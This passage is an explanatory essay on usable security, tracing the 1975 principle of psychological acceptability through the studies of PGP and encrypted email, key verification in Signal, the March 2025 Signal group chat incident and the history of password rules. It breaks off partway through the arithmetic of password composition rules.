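# Psychological Acceptability and the Rise of Usable Security Research

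## What the 1975 principle says and why it was neglected

Psychological acceptability is the computer security design principle that a protection mechanism, such as a password or a list of the people who may open a file, should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. It should also match their own idea of what they want protected. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, lists it last of eight design principles. Both men worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a system called Multics let many people share one large computer. Their main concern was how users of such a system could share some information and keep the rest private.

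The principle matters because even a well-designed mechanism can fail to protect anything if people leave it off, set it up wrongly or work around it. Usable security, the field that studies whether people can and do use security measures correctly, took up the principle in earnest only about twenty years after 1975. The same question arises again with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf and sometimes stop to ask for approval.

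### The eight principles

Nobody in 1975 had a method for building a large system free of security flaws, and Saltzer and Schroeder admitted as much. What they had was experience, which they condensed into eight rules of design:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless some rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority.
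- Open design: rely on secret keys or passwords, never on a secret design.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, in separate hands.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the privileges the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: have users share as little machinery as possible.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy to use and close to the way users think about it.

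Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings", not as laws. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designers should check that they have dealt with the trouble or that it does not matter.

A designer can do that checking at a desk for much of the list. In *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, Saltzer (1974) counted about 300 program modules, out of 2,000, that could compromise Multics. But somebody has to watch users to learn whether they find a mechanism easy and how they picture it, and the three-sentence entry on psychological acceptability contains no advice on how to do this.

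### Habit and error

Those three sentences contain two separate claims, one of which is about habit. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the interface should be easy to use "so that users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". In the same way, a front door that latches as it swings shut protects the house even on days when no one would have remembered to turn a key.

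The row of dots that hides a password as it is typed works like the latch, and Multics already had a version of it. Terminals then printed on paper, so Multics either switched the printer off while the user typed the password or first printed a smear of characters where the password would appear. Saltzer noted that an alternative was to train users to tear off the paper and destroy it, but he thought that hiding the password for them encouraged a concern for security. It also spared them the awkwardness of hiding a password from a boss looking over their shoulder.

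The other claim is that users make fewer mistakes the more closely the mechanism matches their "mental image" of the protection they want. A user who has to translate that image into "a radically different specification language" will make errors. For example, suppose someone wants only their family to see an online photo album. Ticking names on a list of relatives matches that goal, but if they have to translate it into settings for links, followers and inherited folder permissions, they may well make the album public by mistake.

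Saltzer had a real example of this from Multics, where each file had an access control list naming the users who could open it and what each could do. Multics applied the first entry that matched a user, so order mattered. A list that denied Smith and then admitted everyone on the Inventory project kept Smith out, but reversing the entries would have let Smith in. An early version of Multics also attached one shared appendix of entries to every list in a directory (a folder, in today's terms). The appendix prevented automatic sorting, so users had to order the entries themselves, and a single change to it could affect each file in the directory differently. This led to frequent mistakes and confusion, so the designers replaced the appendix with a less flexible scheme that people could understand.

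A control can be easy to use and still not do what its users want. A single button that shares a file with the whole world is easy to use, but wrong for nearly everyone who presses it. A user who shuts out a colleague by accident soon hears about it, but Saltzer warned that one who lets in too many people "may not discover his mistake until too late".

The principle came out of Multics. In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder list it among four principles that revise material from the 1974 article. The earlier wording asked for "naturalness, ease of use, and simplicity", so that users would apply the mechanisms routinely and automatically. It did not include the word "correctly" or mention mental images. Saltzer raised that second idea near the end of the article, where he named the complexity of the user interface as the second serious weakness of Multics. He wrote that defaults only hid the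 complexity and did not help a user with an unusual need. He proposed learning how typical users describe to themselves the protection they want, then building interfaces that let them specify it directly. The part of the principle about error therefore seems to have begun as an admission about a weakness in Saltzer and Schroeder's own system.

### Kerckhoffs's sixth requirement

The wish for easy security is much older than computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher. The last was that the system be easy to use, without mental strain or knowledge of a long series of rules, because of the circumstances in which soldiers would have to use it. His third requirement, that correspondents be able to remember the key without written notes, also concerns what people can manage, and passwords later raised the same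 issue. He also repeated an account that the French had let their ciphers lapse in 1814, so Napoleon's orders to his distant garrisons went out in plain French and the enemy seized most of them.

Kerckhoffs reported that everybody accepted his last three requirements, including ease of use, and that the disputes were over the first three. Richard Smith (2012) observed in *Security Design Principles* that most experts now recognise a single "Kerckhoffs's principle". It is one of the disputed requirements, that a system must not depend on its design staying secret. Dorothy Denning's 1982 textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* again listed ease of use as one of three general requirements for a cryptosystem, in a passage that Mike Godwin (1993) copied into an email, *Interesting quotation from Denning's book on cryptography*. People kept stating the idea, and hardly anyone disagreed with it.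 That may be partly why it was neglected, since people have little reason to test a requirement that nobody contests.

### Prescripts

Some protection is inconvenient on purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, meant to leave room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. They were worried about the administrator. Somebody in a shared system has to be able to change an absent colleague's access lists, and anyone who can do that can get at everything. Other institutions put checks on such powers. Police officers need a warrant to search a house, and a savings bank manager must advertise the loss of a passbook in the newspaper before paying out on it.

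A prescript would attach a check of this kind to the list. When an administrator tried to change the list, the computer might do nothing special, log the administrator's identity, or hold the change for a day as a "cooling-off" period. It might wait until a second person attempted the same change (the "buddy" system) or until one designated person sent a signal (the "court order"). Saltzer and Schroeder added that the computer could also invoke a prescript at every access to a file, though they conceded that nobody had developed the idea very far.

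The Multics designers had considered something similar, a "trap" that would run a small program before letting a user into a file, for instance to ask another logged-in user for approval. They shelved the plan because running the program safely required a lot of extra machinery. Checking at every read or write would also have added too much overhead, while checking only when the file was first opened would have made permission hard to withdraw later. None of Saltzer's reasons concerned the burden on the person who would have to keep giving approval.

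A permission prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse a specific action by a program, is a prescript in this sense, and it is hard to reconcile with psychological acceptability. The principle calls for protection that people apply routinely and automatically, as they should when locking a door, but people who approve requests that way are no longer exercising the judgment the prompt was supposed to bring in.

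### The record from 1975 to the mid-1990s

In December 1985 the US Department of Defense (1985) issued its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book. It graded computer systems from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection), and manufacturers could use it to learn what to build if they wanted to sell to the military. Smith (2012) writes, in the version of his review published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, that it included most of the 1975 principles.

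Some of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles are easy to spot in the six fundamental requirements behind the grades: an explicit security policy, labels for the sensitivity of data, identification of users, an audit log, mechanisms open to independent evaluation, and continuous protection of those mechanisms against tampering. Deciding each access according to who requests it is complete mediation. The "need-to-know" rule, which appears under security policy, is their own example of least privilege. Even the audit log has a forerunner in their paper, which mentions recording break-ins as a doubtful addition. None of the six requirements concerns ease of use. The government's evaluators also examined commercial products outside the settings where people would use them, so they were poorly placed to notice when users could not cope.

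In a review covering a longer period, Smith judged that five of the eight principles still thrive: least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. He found that the security community had ignored or abandoned economy of mechanism, complete mediation and psychological acceptability. He wrote that the last is "honored more in breach than observance", and his main example was the password, to which users are at most resigned. This is one expert's reading of textbooks, curriculum standards and common practice, not a measurement. But Smith had no prior commitment to promoting usability. He had left the principle out of the list in his own textbook, and said in the review that a version of it would have been a worthwhile addition.

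Researchers also paid little attention to usability. In *Passwords Security*, Zviran and Haga (1990) reported that nobody had published empirical work on how people use passwords since a 1979 study by Robert Morris and Ken Thompson. In *User-Centered Security* (1996), which called for security with usability as a primary goal, Zurko and Simon looked for published studies that applied usability methods to secure systems and found two since 1985.

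A claim that no studies exist may only mean that the search missed them. Zurko and Simon themselves noted that much of the work on user-friendly security had appeared in human-computer interaction publications, outside the security field. Still, two papers in a decade is very few for one of eight famous principles, even if the true number was several times that.

### Explanations for the neglect

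Zurko and Simon attribute much of this neglect to the military, where most research on secure systems began. Armed forces select and train people to follow procedures, however onerous, and designers who expect that obedience feel less pressure to make systems easy to use.

Zviran and Haga's survey offers some evidence on whether users really obeyed. They sent 2,000 questionnaires to students, faculty and staff at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, whose mainframe gave access to computers across the Defense Department's network. They got 997 back, 860 of them from people who used passwords. The Department recommended at least six characters, but 47% of the passwords were shorter. 79.5% of the users never changed their passwords. 23.3% had written the password down, most often on something they kept in a wallet, although only 9.7% said they had difficulty remembering it.

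These results are self-reported, half of those asked did not reply, and the respondents were given recommendations, not orders. Discipline may also be looser at a graduate school than on a warship. But if military discipline made up for awkward security, there should have been more sign of it here. The explanation may still be right about what designers assumed, but it looks wrong about how users behave. Kerckhoffs, also writing for an army, had concluded the opposite, that soldiers need an easy system because of the conditions they work in.

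In one of the two studies that Zurko and Simon found, Mosteller and Ballas had a secure interactive system log the error messages in each user's sessions. The pattern of errors did not change as users gained experience, which is evidence against the related idea that early users managed because they were experts. The study covered only one system, and long experience with a system is not quite expertise. But the result agrees with what happened on Multics, where users at a leading technical university kept making mistakes until the designers changed the design.

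An inability to measure usability cannot explain the neglect in the 1990s. By then, researchers could give representative users a task, count their errors, time them, and ask how satisfied they were. The other study, by Karat, describes a team that set a usability target for a security application and met it with mock-ups and repeated rounds of testing, the same methods that worked for other products. It is less clear whether security researchers could easily have used such methods in 1975, though Saltzer's group noticed frequent mistakes without them.

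A better explanation seems to be that there was little reward for making security usable. Zurko and Simon describe a field that valued mathematical rigour over usability and spent much effort trying to make one formal model of military secrecy cover every kind of system. Smith thought that psychological acceptability carried more weight in 2012 than it once had, but that cost often outweighed it. He thought economy of mechanism had declined for a similar reason, because companies depend on selling new features and there is no market for simplicity. Incentives thus also explain the neglect of economy of mechanism, which has nothing to do with whether users are obedient or expert.

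Saltzer and Schroeder also defined "protection" to exclude devices that only prevent accidents, because a safeguard that a user can deliberately bypass will not stop an attacker. This reasoning is right about attackers, but the definition left honest users' slips at the edge of the subject.

### Keys, signatures and phishing

By the mid-1990s ordinary computer users were beginning to encounter encryption, which is much further from everyday experience than a password. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In traditional ciphers the sender and the recipient share one secret key, which they must exchange beforehand. Public-key cryptography instead gives each person a pair of mathematically linked keys, one to publish and one to keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it.

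The pair also works for signing. The holder uses the secret key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the published key can check that the message came from the holder and that nobody has altered it since. The word "key" is not much help to a newcomer, because people do not give strangers copies of their house keys, and an ordinary key that locks a box also opens it.

The mathematics also doesn't show who owns a key. An impostor can publish a key under someone else's name, and people who trust it will encrypt secrets that the impostor can read.

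Phishing exploits the same sort of doubt about who is at the other end. The attacker sends a message that seems to come from, say, the victim's bank, with a link to a copy of the bank's login page. The victim types in the password, which identifies only the customer and not the bank, and the attacker then has it.

Zurko and Simon compared how two email systems tried to establish who owned each key. Privacy-Enhanced Mail relied on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for keys, and usability problems with this arrangement kept it from wide use. Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, left the decision to users. For each key in their collection, users stated how far they trusted it to certify other keys (unknown, untrusted, marginally trusted or completely trusted), and they set how many signatures a new key needed before PGP would accept it. Zurko and Simon called this a step in the right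 direction because it put the user at the centre, but they doubted that casual computer users could manage their keys well enough to stay safe.

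## The PGP 5.0 experiment and encrypted messages since

Zurko and Simon doubted that casual computer users could manage PGP keys safely, but they had no test results to draw on. Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested this in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* using PGP 5.0, which its makers advertised as making cryptography "accessible for novice computer users". They chose it because its buttons and menus seemed well designed by the standards of ordinary software. They reasoned that if people still failed with it, security must need more than ordinary good design.

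### A definition of usable security

Whitten and Tygar first had to say what would count as failure. They counted security software as usable if its intended users:

1. reliably learn which security tasks they need to perform;
2. can work out how to perform them;
3. do not make dangerous errors; and
4. are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it.

"Why Johnny Can't Encrypt" cites Zurko and Simon but not Saltzer and Schroeder, although its last two conditions for usable security software resemble the 1975 principle's points about error and habit. The condition that users learn which security tasks they need to perform is new. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about mechanisms that users already knew they had, but someone who has just installed PGP may not know that they need a copy of their friend's key.

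Whitten and Tygar also named five properties that make security hard to design for:

- The unmotivated user: security is usually a secondary task, something people must do on the way to what they want. They sit down to send email, and they tend to put off learning about security or assume that it is working.
- Abstraction: security often depends on general rules about who may do what. Programmers write such rules all the time, and most other people never do.
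- Lack of feedback: the state of a system's security is hard to sum up on a screen. Only the user knows what they wanted, so the software can't do much checking for mistakes.
- The barn door: once a secret has been unprotected, even for a moment, nobody can be sure that an attacker has not read it.
- The weakest link: an attacker needs only one mistake, so users have to attend to everything.

Some of these also apply to other software (a spreadsheet is full of abstract rules). The last two are more specific to security, and together they rule out trial and error, which is how most people learn a program. In a word processor, users can undo a bad guess.

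### The campaign test

The researchers began with a cognitive walkthrough, working through PGP themselves and trying to imagine what a novice would think at each step. They then recruited twelve people aged 20 to 49, all experienced with email. Their occupations ranged from graphic artist to medical student, and none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography.

Each participant played the volunteer coordinator of a political campaign and had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to the campaign manager and four other team members in a signed and encrypted email. This required generating a key pair, making the public key available, fetching the five recipients' public keys, signing the message with the participant's own private key, and encrypting it with the recipients' keys.

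Participants had 90 minutes, the manuals, and a short lesson on the email program. A researcher answered their email as the team members. If the secret arrived unencrypted, the "manager" replied to say so and stressed the importance of encryption. If a participant used the wrong key, a "team member" complained that the message was unreadable.

The instructions asked for encryption outright, so the test could not show whether people would have thought of it for themselves. It did leave them to discover that they needed other people's keys. The twelve sessions went as follows:

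| Outcome after 90 minutes | Participants |
|---|---|
| Never worked out how to encrypt | 1 |
| Made new key pairs on the team's behalf and encrypted with those | 1 |
| Encrypted with only their own public key and never reached the whole team correctly | 5 |
| Encrypted with only their own public key, then got it right after prompting | 2 |
| Encrypted correctly, but only to the campaign manager | 1 |
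| Encrypted correctly to the team without making the own-key mistake | 2 |

Four of the twelve people therefore sent correctly encrypted email to the team, though this count slightly overstates their success. One team member had an older type of key and could not read a message encrypted for the whole group, and only two of the four got him a copy he could open. Another of the four spent 25 minutes trying to decrypt a reply and failed.

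Three participants, none of them among the four, sent the secret unencrypted. Two noticed immediately, but the third seems to have believed that PGP was encrypting his mail automatically. All three made the mistake while exploring how the program worked.

Few participants worried about forged keys. Eight fetched the team's keys from a key server, a public directory where anyone can post a key under any name. Three of them wondered whether to trust the keys, and none used the validity and trust labels that PGP provided for judging them. Whitten and Tygar suggested hiding these labels from beginners. They thought most people wanted protection from eavesdroppers rather than from impostors with false keys, and should learn to encrypt first. Messaging apps later did much the same for all users, encrypting messages without requiring them to check keys.

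### The own-key mistake

Seven of the twelve encrypted the team's message with only their own public keys. They probably reasoned that a sender should lock a message with her own key, as she would lock her own desk drawer. But if Ana encrypts a message to Ben with her public key, only her private key can decrypt it, so Ben can't read it.

She should have used Ben's public key, because only Ben holds the private key that can decrypt the message. Nothing in her experience of metal keys suggests locking a box with somebody else's key. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, her mental image was "Ben can read this", and she had to translate that into a statement about keys to use PGP.

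PGP showed no error, since people do sometimes encrypt things for themselves. The only sign of trouble came from the recipients, and one participant never seemed to understand the problem even after the team had told him twice. The man who made key pairs for the team came closer, because he understood that each recipient needed a key, but he missed that recipients must hold their own private keys.

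Mistakenly encrypting a message with one's own key exposes nothing. But the work still has to get done, and a person whose encrypted messages keep failing will be tempted to send the itinerary unencrypted.

### What twelve people can establish

Twelve participants are too few for a precise estimate. Even if Whitten and Tygar had drawn them at random, four successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The participants also got unequal amounts of help, depending on what they asked. Whitten and Tygar replied that they were looking for extreme problems, and that extra help could hide a problem but not create one. That seems right, since a mistake that seven people in twelve make is not rare.

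All twelve participants were also new to PGP, and the test covered only their first session. Those who persisted would presumably have improved, but many were so frustrated that Whitten and Tygar thought they would have given up in real life.

The broader conclusion, that ordinary interface design is not enough for security, is harder to draw from a study of one product. It depends on PGP 5.0 being well designed by ordinary standards, and the walkthrough found faults that any reviewer might have caught. PGP displayed the word "encoding" while it was encrypting. It marked two types of key with blue and brass icons but explained them only in a 132-page manual. It prompted users to back up their keys somewhere other than the main hard drive, then offered its own folder on that drive as the default. The study also did not compare PGP with an improved version, so some of the failures may have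 come from ordinary bad design.

*Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, 2006) describes another explanation, from Simson Garfinkel, who blamed PGP's underlying system for certifying keys. A better interface should let people manage their keys if the interface was the problem, but if Garfinkel was right, it will help less than relieving users of that task.

### Later tests of encrypted email

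In *Johnny 2* (2005), Garfinkel and Robert Miller tested automatic key management on 43 people who had never used secure email. Their software created keys and signed messages automatically. It also remembered which key each correspondent had used and coloured incoming messages according to whether the signer was familiar. Users became significantly less likely to fall for an impostor's emails overall, though an attacker who wrote from an address they had never seen could still fool them. Some pressed the Encrypt button while sending the secret to the attacker, hoping this would protect it, although the recipient of an encrypted message can still read it.

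PGP had become more automatic by version 9, which Sheng and colleagues tested on six novices. It decrypted incoming mail automatically, and all six managed that task. It was also meant to encrypt outgoing mail in the background, but none of them succeeded in encrypting or signing a message. PGP did not indicate during writing whether it would encrypt, confirmed encryption only after the message had gone, and showed nothing when a message went out unprotected. The users kept clicking on a toolbar that belonged to a different encryption system. This was a pilot study and its numbers mean little, but it points to a specific problem with hiding encryption from users, who then cannot tell when it is missing.

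*Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence that the 1999 results were not specific to PGP 5.0. The study tested Mailvelope, a well-reviewed browser extension that added PGP to webmail such as Gmail. Twenty students took part in pairs of friends, with each friend in a separate room. One friend had to send the other a social security number for a tax return, and the other had to reply with a code.

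One of the ten pairs finished, after 45 minutes, and one of its members had already learned about public-key cryptography. Seven pairs, including the successful one, encrypted a message with the sender's own public key. Three pairs generated a key pair in the friend's name. One participant sent his friend his private key and its password, which together would let anyone decrypt messages meant for him. The students gave Mailvelope an average of 34.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey.

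The product, its icons and the generation of users were all different, yet people made the same two mistakes about whose key to use. That favours Garfinkel's explanation over one based on a particular flaw in PGP 5.0's interface. Students at one American university are a narrow sample, and they too were using the program for the first time. But if better icons could stop people from using their own key by mistake, sixteen years of redesign would probably have fixed the problem.

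Even when software manages the keys, designers must decide how much of the rest of the encryption process to hide from users. *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes* (2015), from the same group, examined this question with two versions of a Gmail add-on called Private WebMail, both of which handled the keys automatically. In the automatic version, one click encrypted and sent the message. In the manual version, the user clicked to encrypt, saw the message turn into scrambled text, and clicked again to send. The researchers assigned each of 51 people to one version and gave them six tasks, such as sending bank details to a new employer.

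The manual version scored 81.1 for usability and the automatic version 79.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users of the two versions did about equally well on questions about who could read their messages (83% and 85% correct). They sent sensitive information unprotected in only 6 of 306 tasks.

The researchers conclude in the abstract that the two versions also did equally well at helping users understand and avoid mistakes, but the data can't support that. They calculated that they would have needed 774 participants to detect a ten-point difference on those measures. The study does show that an extra step and a screen of gibberish did not make the tool noticeably less pleasant to use.

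This complicates the case for hiding everything, and the automatic version did not really hide the encryption either. Users turned encryption on for each message, the encrypted area had its own colours, and after each click the program paused for a second and a half per recipient to show whom it was encrypting for. The pause was not technically necessary, but the designers added it because encryption in an earlier version had finished so quickly that users weren't sure anything had happened.

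Automatic keys have a drawback, though, because someone has to hand them out. According to the Mailvelope paper, earlier tools of this kind were less secure than PGP because they relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds users' keys.

### Encryption as the default

Messaging apps hid encryption keys from users on a far larger scale. They use end-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and the recipient's devices can undo, so the company carrying the message cannot read it. Signal, a free app built for encrypted messaging, supplied the design. In April 2016, WhatsApp extended encryption based on that design to more than a billion people, most of whom only had to install an update. By 2026 WhatsApp had about 3.5 billion users, according to *Send and Pretend* (2026), a study of encrypted group chats.

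Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, describe how Signal worked at the time:

1. A new user proves that they control a phone number. The app then creates a long-term identity key pair and a hundred single-use key pairs, and uploads the public halves to Signal's server.
2. When Alice first writes to Bob, her app fetches his public identity key and one of his single-use keys from the server. Her app and Bob's each compute the same shared secret from their keys.
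3. Both apps derive fresh keys from that secret and use them to encrypt and decrypt messages.
4. Alice's app stores Bob's identity key and warns her if it ever changes.

Almost all the steps that defeated Whitten and Tygar's participants are automatic here. Users don't have to generate, publish or fetch keys, and they can't pick the wrong key or forget to encrypt. Bob's phone leaves its keys on the server in advance, so Alice can write to him while it is switched off. A Mailvelope user had to wait for a friend to install the extension, make a key and send it, and two of the ten recipients did not realize that the block of scrambled text meant they had to do this.

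In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) found that WhatsApp and Viber encrypted everything, while Facebook Messenger still started chats unencrypted and kept encryption in a separate "Secret Conversation" mode.

A company like WhatsApp can do this because it writes the software at both ends and runs the directory of keys. No single company controls email in this way, so the sender and recipient may use programs from different companies, and either one may lack a key.

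### Checking a contact's key

The directory is also the weak point. If an attacker or a court gains control of the server, the server can send Alice the attacker's key when she asks for Bob's, and do the same to Bob. The attacker then decrypts each message, reads and re-encrypts it, and passes it on. Alice and Bob see an ordinary conversation. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, and it has probably happened. Dutch police announced in 2018 that they had decrypted 258,000 messages from the encrypted service IronChat, and journalists later concluded that the police had most likely swapped the users' keys.

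The apps defend against man-in-the-middle attacks by letting people compare keys. Each app turns the keys into a code, which two friends can read to each other over the phone or scan from each other's screens. If the codes match, nobody is in the middle. Researchers call this an authentication ceremony, and it is the only part of key management that the apps left to their users.

Schröder and colleagues staged a man-in-the-middle attack on 28 computer science students in Vienna, who were using Signal to chat with a researcher called Bob. All of them noticed a problem, because their messages stopped going through and Signal displayed a notice that Bob had a new key. Four accepted the new key without reading the text. Eight never found the page for comparing keys. Seven compared the keys correctly, but only three of them suspected an attack when the comparison failed.

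Thirteen students wrongly believed they had verified Bob. Six thought accepting his new key verified him. Another four had met Bob or asked him questions only he could answer.

Asking questions to confirm Bob's identity fails here because Bob really is at the other end, and the attacker relays his answers. The students checked the person when they needed to check the connection. Like the own-key mistake, this follows naturally from everyday experience, where asking questions is a sensible way to find out who someone is.

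Instruction helps a good deal. Vaziripour and colleagues asked pairs of friends to send a credit card number over WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger, and to make sure that they were talking to each other and that nobody else could read it. Twelve pairs got only a general warning about threats and completed the ceremony in 14% of attempts. Most relied on video calls or questions about shared memories. Another 24 pairs first read slides explaining that they needed to compare a "key", though not how to find it, and succeeded in 79% of attempts. Their success rate was 96% with Viber, 79% with WhatsApp and 63% with Messenger. Viber probably did best because it led users through the process and placed a call for them to read out the code.

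Finding and finishing the ceremony still took an average of about eleven minutes per contact. The researchers then added prompts for the ceremony to Signal and simplified the steps. Thirty pairs with no training found and finished it faster, but *Action Needed!* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports that many were still unsure what it was for.

Longer codes are harder to forge but also harder to compare. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023), a study of 162 people, reports that errors that matter for security, such as accepting a code that does not match, became more common as codes grew longer.

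People hardly ever compare keys outside laboratories, according to research reviewed in *Sounds Good?* (2024). *SOAP* (2024) cites a study in which only about half of the participants said they would compare keys again, even after hearing why it mattered.

One argument for still keeping the ceremony is that a server that swapped keys for a million conversations would be caught even if only one pair in a thousand checked, so the few careful users give some protection to everyone else. This helps against mass surveillance but does little for a targeted person who doesn't check. It also relies on careful users understanding what a mismatch means, which most of the seven successful students in Vienna did not.

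The automatic warning about a changed key requires less effort from people. *SOAP* describes a real attack in which someone registered a new key under a journalist's phone number, and Signal notified the journalist's contacts. But the same notice appears when a friend reinstalls the app, so nearly all warnings are false alarms. Signal's message in 2016 suggested reinstallation as an explanation, and three of the Vienna students considered that explanation while they were under attack.

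### Automatic checks and the state of email

The next step would be for software to do the checking too. *Secure Messaging Authentication Ceremonies Are Broken* argues that preventing key swapping would be more useful than asking users to detect it, and suggests using certificates to confirm each user's key. Privacy-Enhanced Mail attempted a similar arrangement before PGP, but in this version the app would handle the certificates.

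Some companies use a different method, key transparency. The provider keeps a public record of which key belongs to which account, and it cannot rewrite that record unnoticed. A user's app checks that the key it received matches the record, and other computers check that everyone sees the same record. A provider that wanted to give Alice a false key for Bob would have to publish it where Bob's own app could find it. *DKVE* (2026), which proposes a decentralised way to validate keys, cites WhatsApp's 2023 account of deploying key transparency and a 2025 explanation from Proton, an encrypted email company.

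Another option is social authentication, which relies on social media accounts that people already recognise. A contact proves that they control an account, and the app links that account to their key. Haring, Tiefenau and colleagues (2024) tested this under attack, which earlier work had not done, and one of 18 participants fell for the attack when using an improved interface.

Email can have automatic keys when one provider runs the service, as Proton does. Managing keys between providers is still difficult, and most email still travels without end-to-end encryption. Demand for encrypted email is hard to judge. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) repeats figures from earlier studies in which 78% of participants called encrypted email important, while more than 60% of users did not know that tools such as PGP existed. These figures are second-hand, and people readily tell researchers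 that privacy is important. The Mailvelope student who said that in real life "I would have just given up and called" may be a better guide to demand.

### The Signal group of March 2025

Checking keys does not tell users whether they have chosen the right recipients for a message. In March 2025 the US national security adviser, Michael Waltz, set up a Signal group in which senior officials discussed plans to bomb the Houthis in Yemen. He added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to the group. Michigan Public reported in *The inside story of how a journalist was sent White House war plans* (2025) that the group had 18 participants, including the vice president and the defence secretary, and that nobody else seemed aware Goldberg was there.

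A White House investigation traced the mistake to Waltz's address book, according to a *Guardian* report summarised by ThePrint. Months earlier, Goldberg had emailed the Trump campaign about a story. Somebody forwarded the email to a spokesman, Brian Hughes, who pasted it, including Goldberg's signature and phone number, into a text message to Waltz. According to Mediaite's *An Extraordinary Twist*, Waltz's iPhone has a function that detects an unknown number and suggests adding it to a contact who seems related. It linked the number to Hughes, and Waltz saved it under Hughes's name. When Waltz later tried to add Hughes to the group, he added Goldberg instead.

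Signal's encryption worked throughout, delivering the plans securely to every member of the group, including Goldberg. Waltz meant to add Hughes, but his phone supplied the wrong number. Key transparency would not have helped, because the key that Signal supplied did belong to that number. Comparing codes face to face with the real Hughes would have exposed the error, because Hughes's phone would have shown a different code. But *Sounds Good?* points out that these ceremonies work only between two people at a time. A group of 18 would need 153 separate comparisons.

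The one visible clue was that Signal listed Goldberg as "JG", which is easy to miss in a list of 18 people, particularly for someone who believes he chose every name on it. Goldberg had a similar problem when he received a connection request from an account called "Michael Waltz" and then had to work out whether the group was real, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation describes in *Security lessons from a Signal group chat*.

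Saltzer had warned in 1974 that someone who gives too many people access may discover the mistake too late. In this case, everyone else learned of it when Goldberg published his story. The Pentagon's inspector general later examined a separate question, whether the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, should have been sending such material over Signal at all. The report, released in December 2025, concluded that he "did not comply" with department policy (McBrien, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth's Signal Use*, 2025) and had put US troops at risk by sharing the plans on his personal phone (Klepper, Toropin and Finley, *Read the full report on Hegseth's use of Signal*, 2025).

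## Password rules and their reversal

People struggled with encrypted email mainly because they misunderstood it. Nearly everyone understands what a password is for, but few people can remember many good ones. For decades, official advice made this harder by calling for organisations to require a mixture of letters, digits and symbols in each password and to make people change it every few months. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for US federal agencies, now forbids both practices.

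### The 1979 study of Unix passwords

The advice began as a response to a weakness in Unix, an operating system that let many people share one computer. Unix at first kept everyone's password in a single readable file. Robert Morris and Ken Thompson worked on Unix at Bell Laboratories, and Morris had seen such a file exposed on an earlier system at MIT. *Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979) describes the accident, in which a software error swapped two files and printed the password file on every terminal as people logged in.

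Unix therefore stopped storing passwords and instead stored a scrambled version of each that is very hard to reverse, now called a hash. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares it with the stored hash.

An attacker who copies the file of hashes can still guess passwords by hashing likely ones and looking for matches. Each guess took 1.25 milliseconds on Morris and Thompson's minicomputer. At that speed, testing a dictionary of 250,000 words would have taken about five minutes, every string of six lower-case letters 107 hours, and every string of six printable characters 29 years.

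Over a long period they gathered 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely:

| Type of password | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 15 | 0.5% |
| Two characters | 72 | 2% |
| Three characters | 464 | 14% |
| Four letters or digits | 477 | 15% |
| Five letters, all upper or all lower case | 706 | 21% |
| Six lower-case letters | 605 | 18% |
| Others found in dictionaries and lists of names | 492 | 15% |
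| All of these | 2,831 | 86% |

A patient attacker could have found every password in the table. The dictionary search alone produced about a third of the collection.

Morris and Thompson wrote that users "could be urged (or forced)" to choose longer passwords or use more kinds of characters. Their own program only urged users. It prompted for a longer password if someone typed fewer than six letters in a single case, or fewer than five characters from a wider mixture, but it accepted a spouse's name.

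Their other defences required nothing from users. They made hashing much slower, which slowed every guess. They also added a random number, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. There were 4,096 possible salts, so an attacker with a large collection of hashes had to test each guess up to 4,096 times.

At another site, administrators stopped letting users choose their passwords and had the computer issue random strings of eight letters and digits. Searching all such strings would have taken 112 years. But the random number generator could produce only a small fraction of them, and a friendly intruder took about a minute to test all the ones it could produce.

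Morris and Thompson did not report whether the people they urged to choose better passwords did so. *How some of the world's most brilliant computer scientists got password policies* (Willison, 2024) reports that the security researcher Stuart Schechter blames them for this omission. Schechter argues that password rules spread for decades without evidence, and that hashing made things worse because administrators could no longer see the passwords people chose. Researchers learned how poorly the rules worked partly because hackers stole and published password databases from large websites.

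The complaint about evidence seems fair. But Morris and Thompson's program did not require a symbol, and hashing fixed a serious problem. Schechter proposes instead to encrypt passwords so that researchers with a private key can study them, but anyone who stole that key could also read every password.

### The arithmetic of composition rules

Composition rules require passwords to contain certain kinds of characters. They are meant to give an attacker more possibilities to test by enlarging the alphabet. A keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, which allows 95⁸, or about 6.6 quadrillion, eight-character passwords. Lower-case letters alone allow 26⁸, or about 209 billion, roughly 32,000 times fewer.

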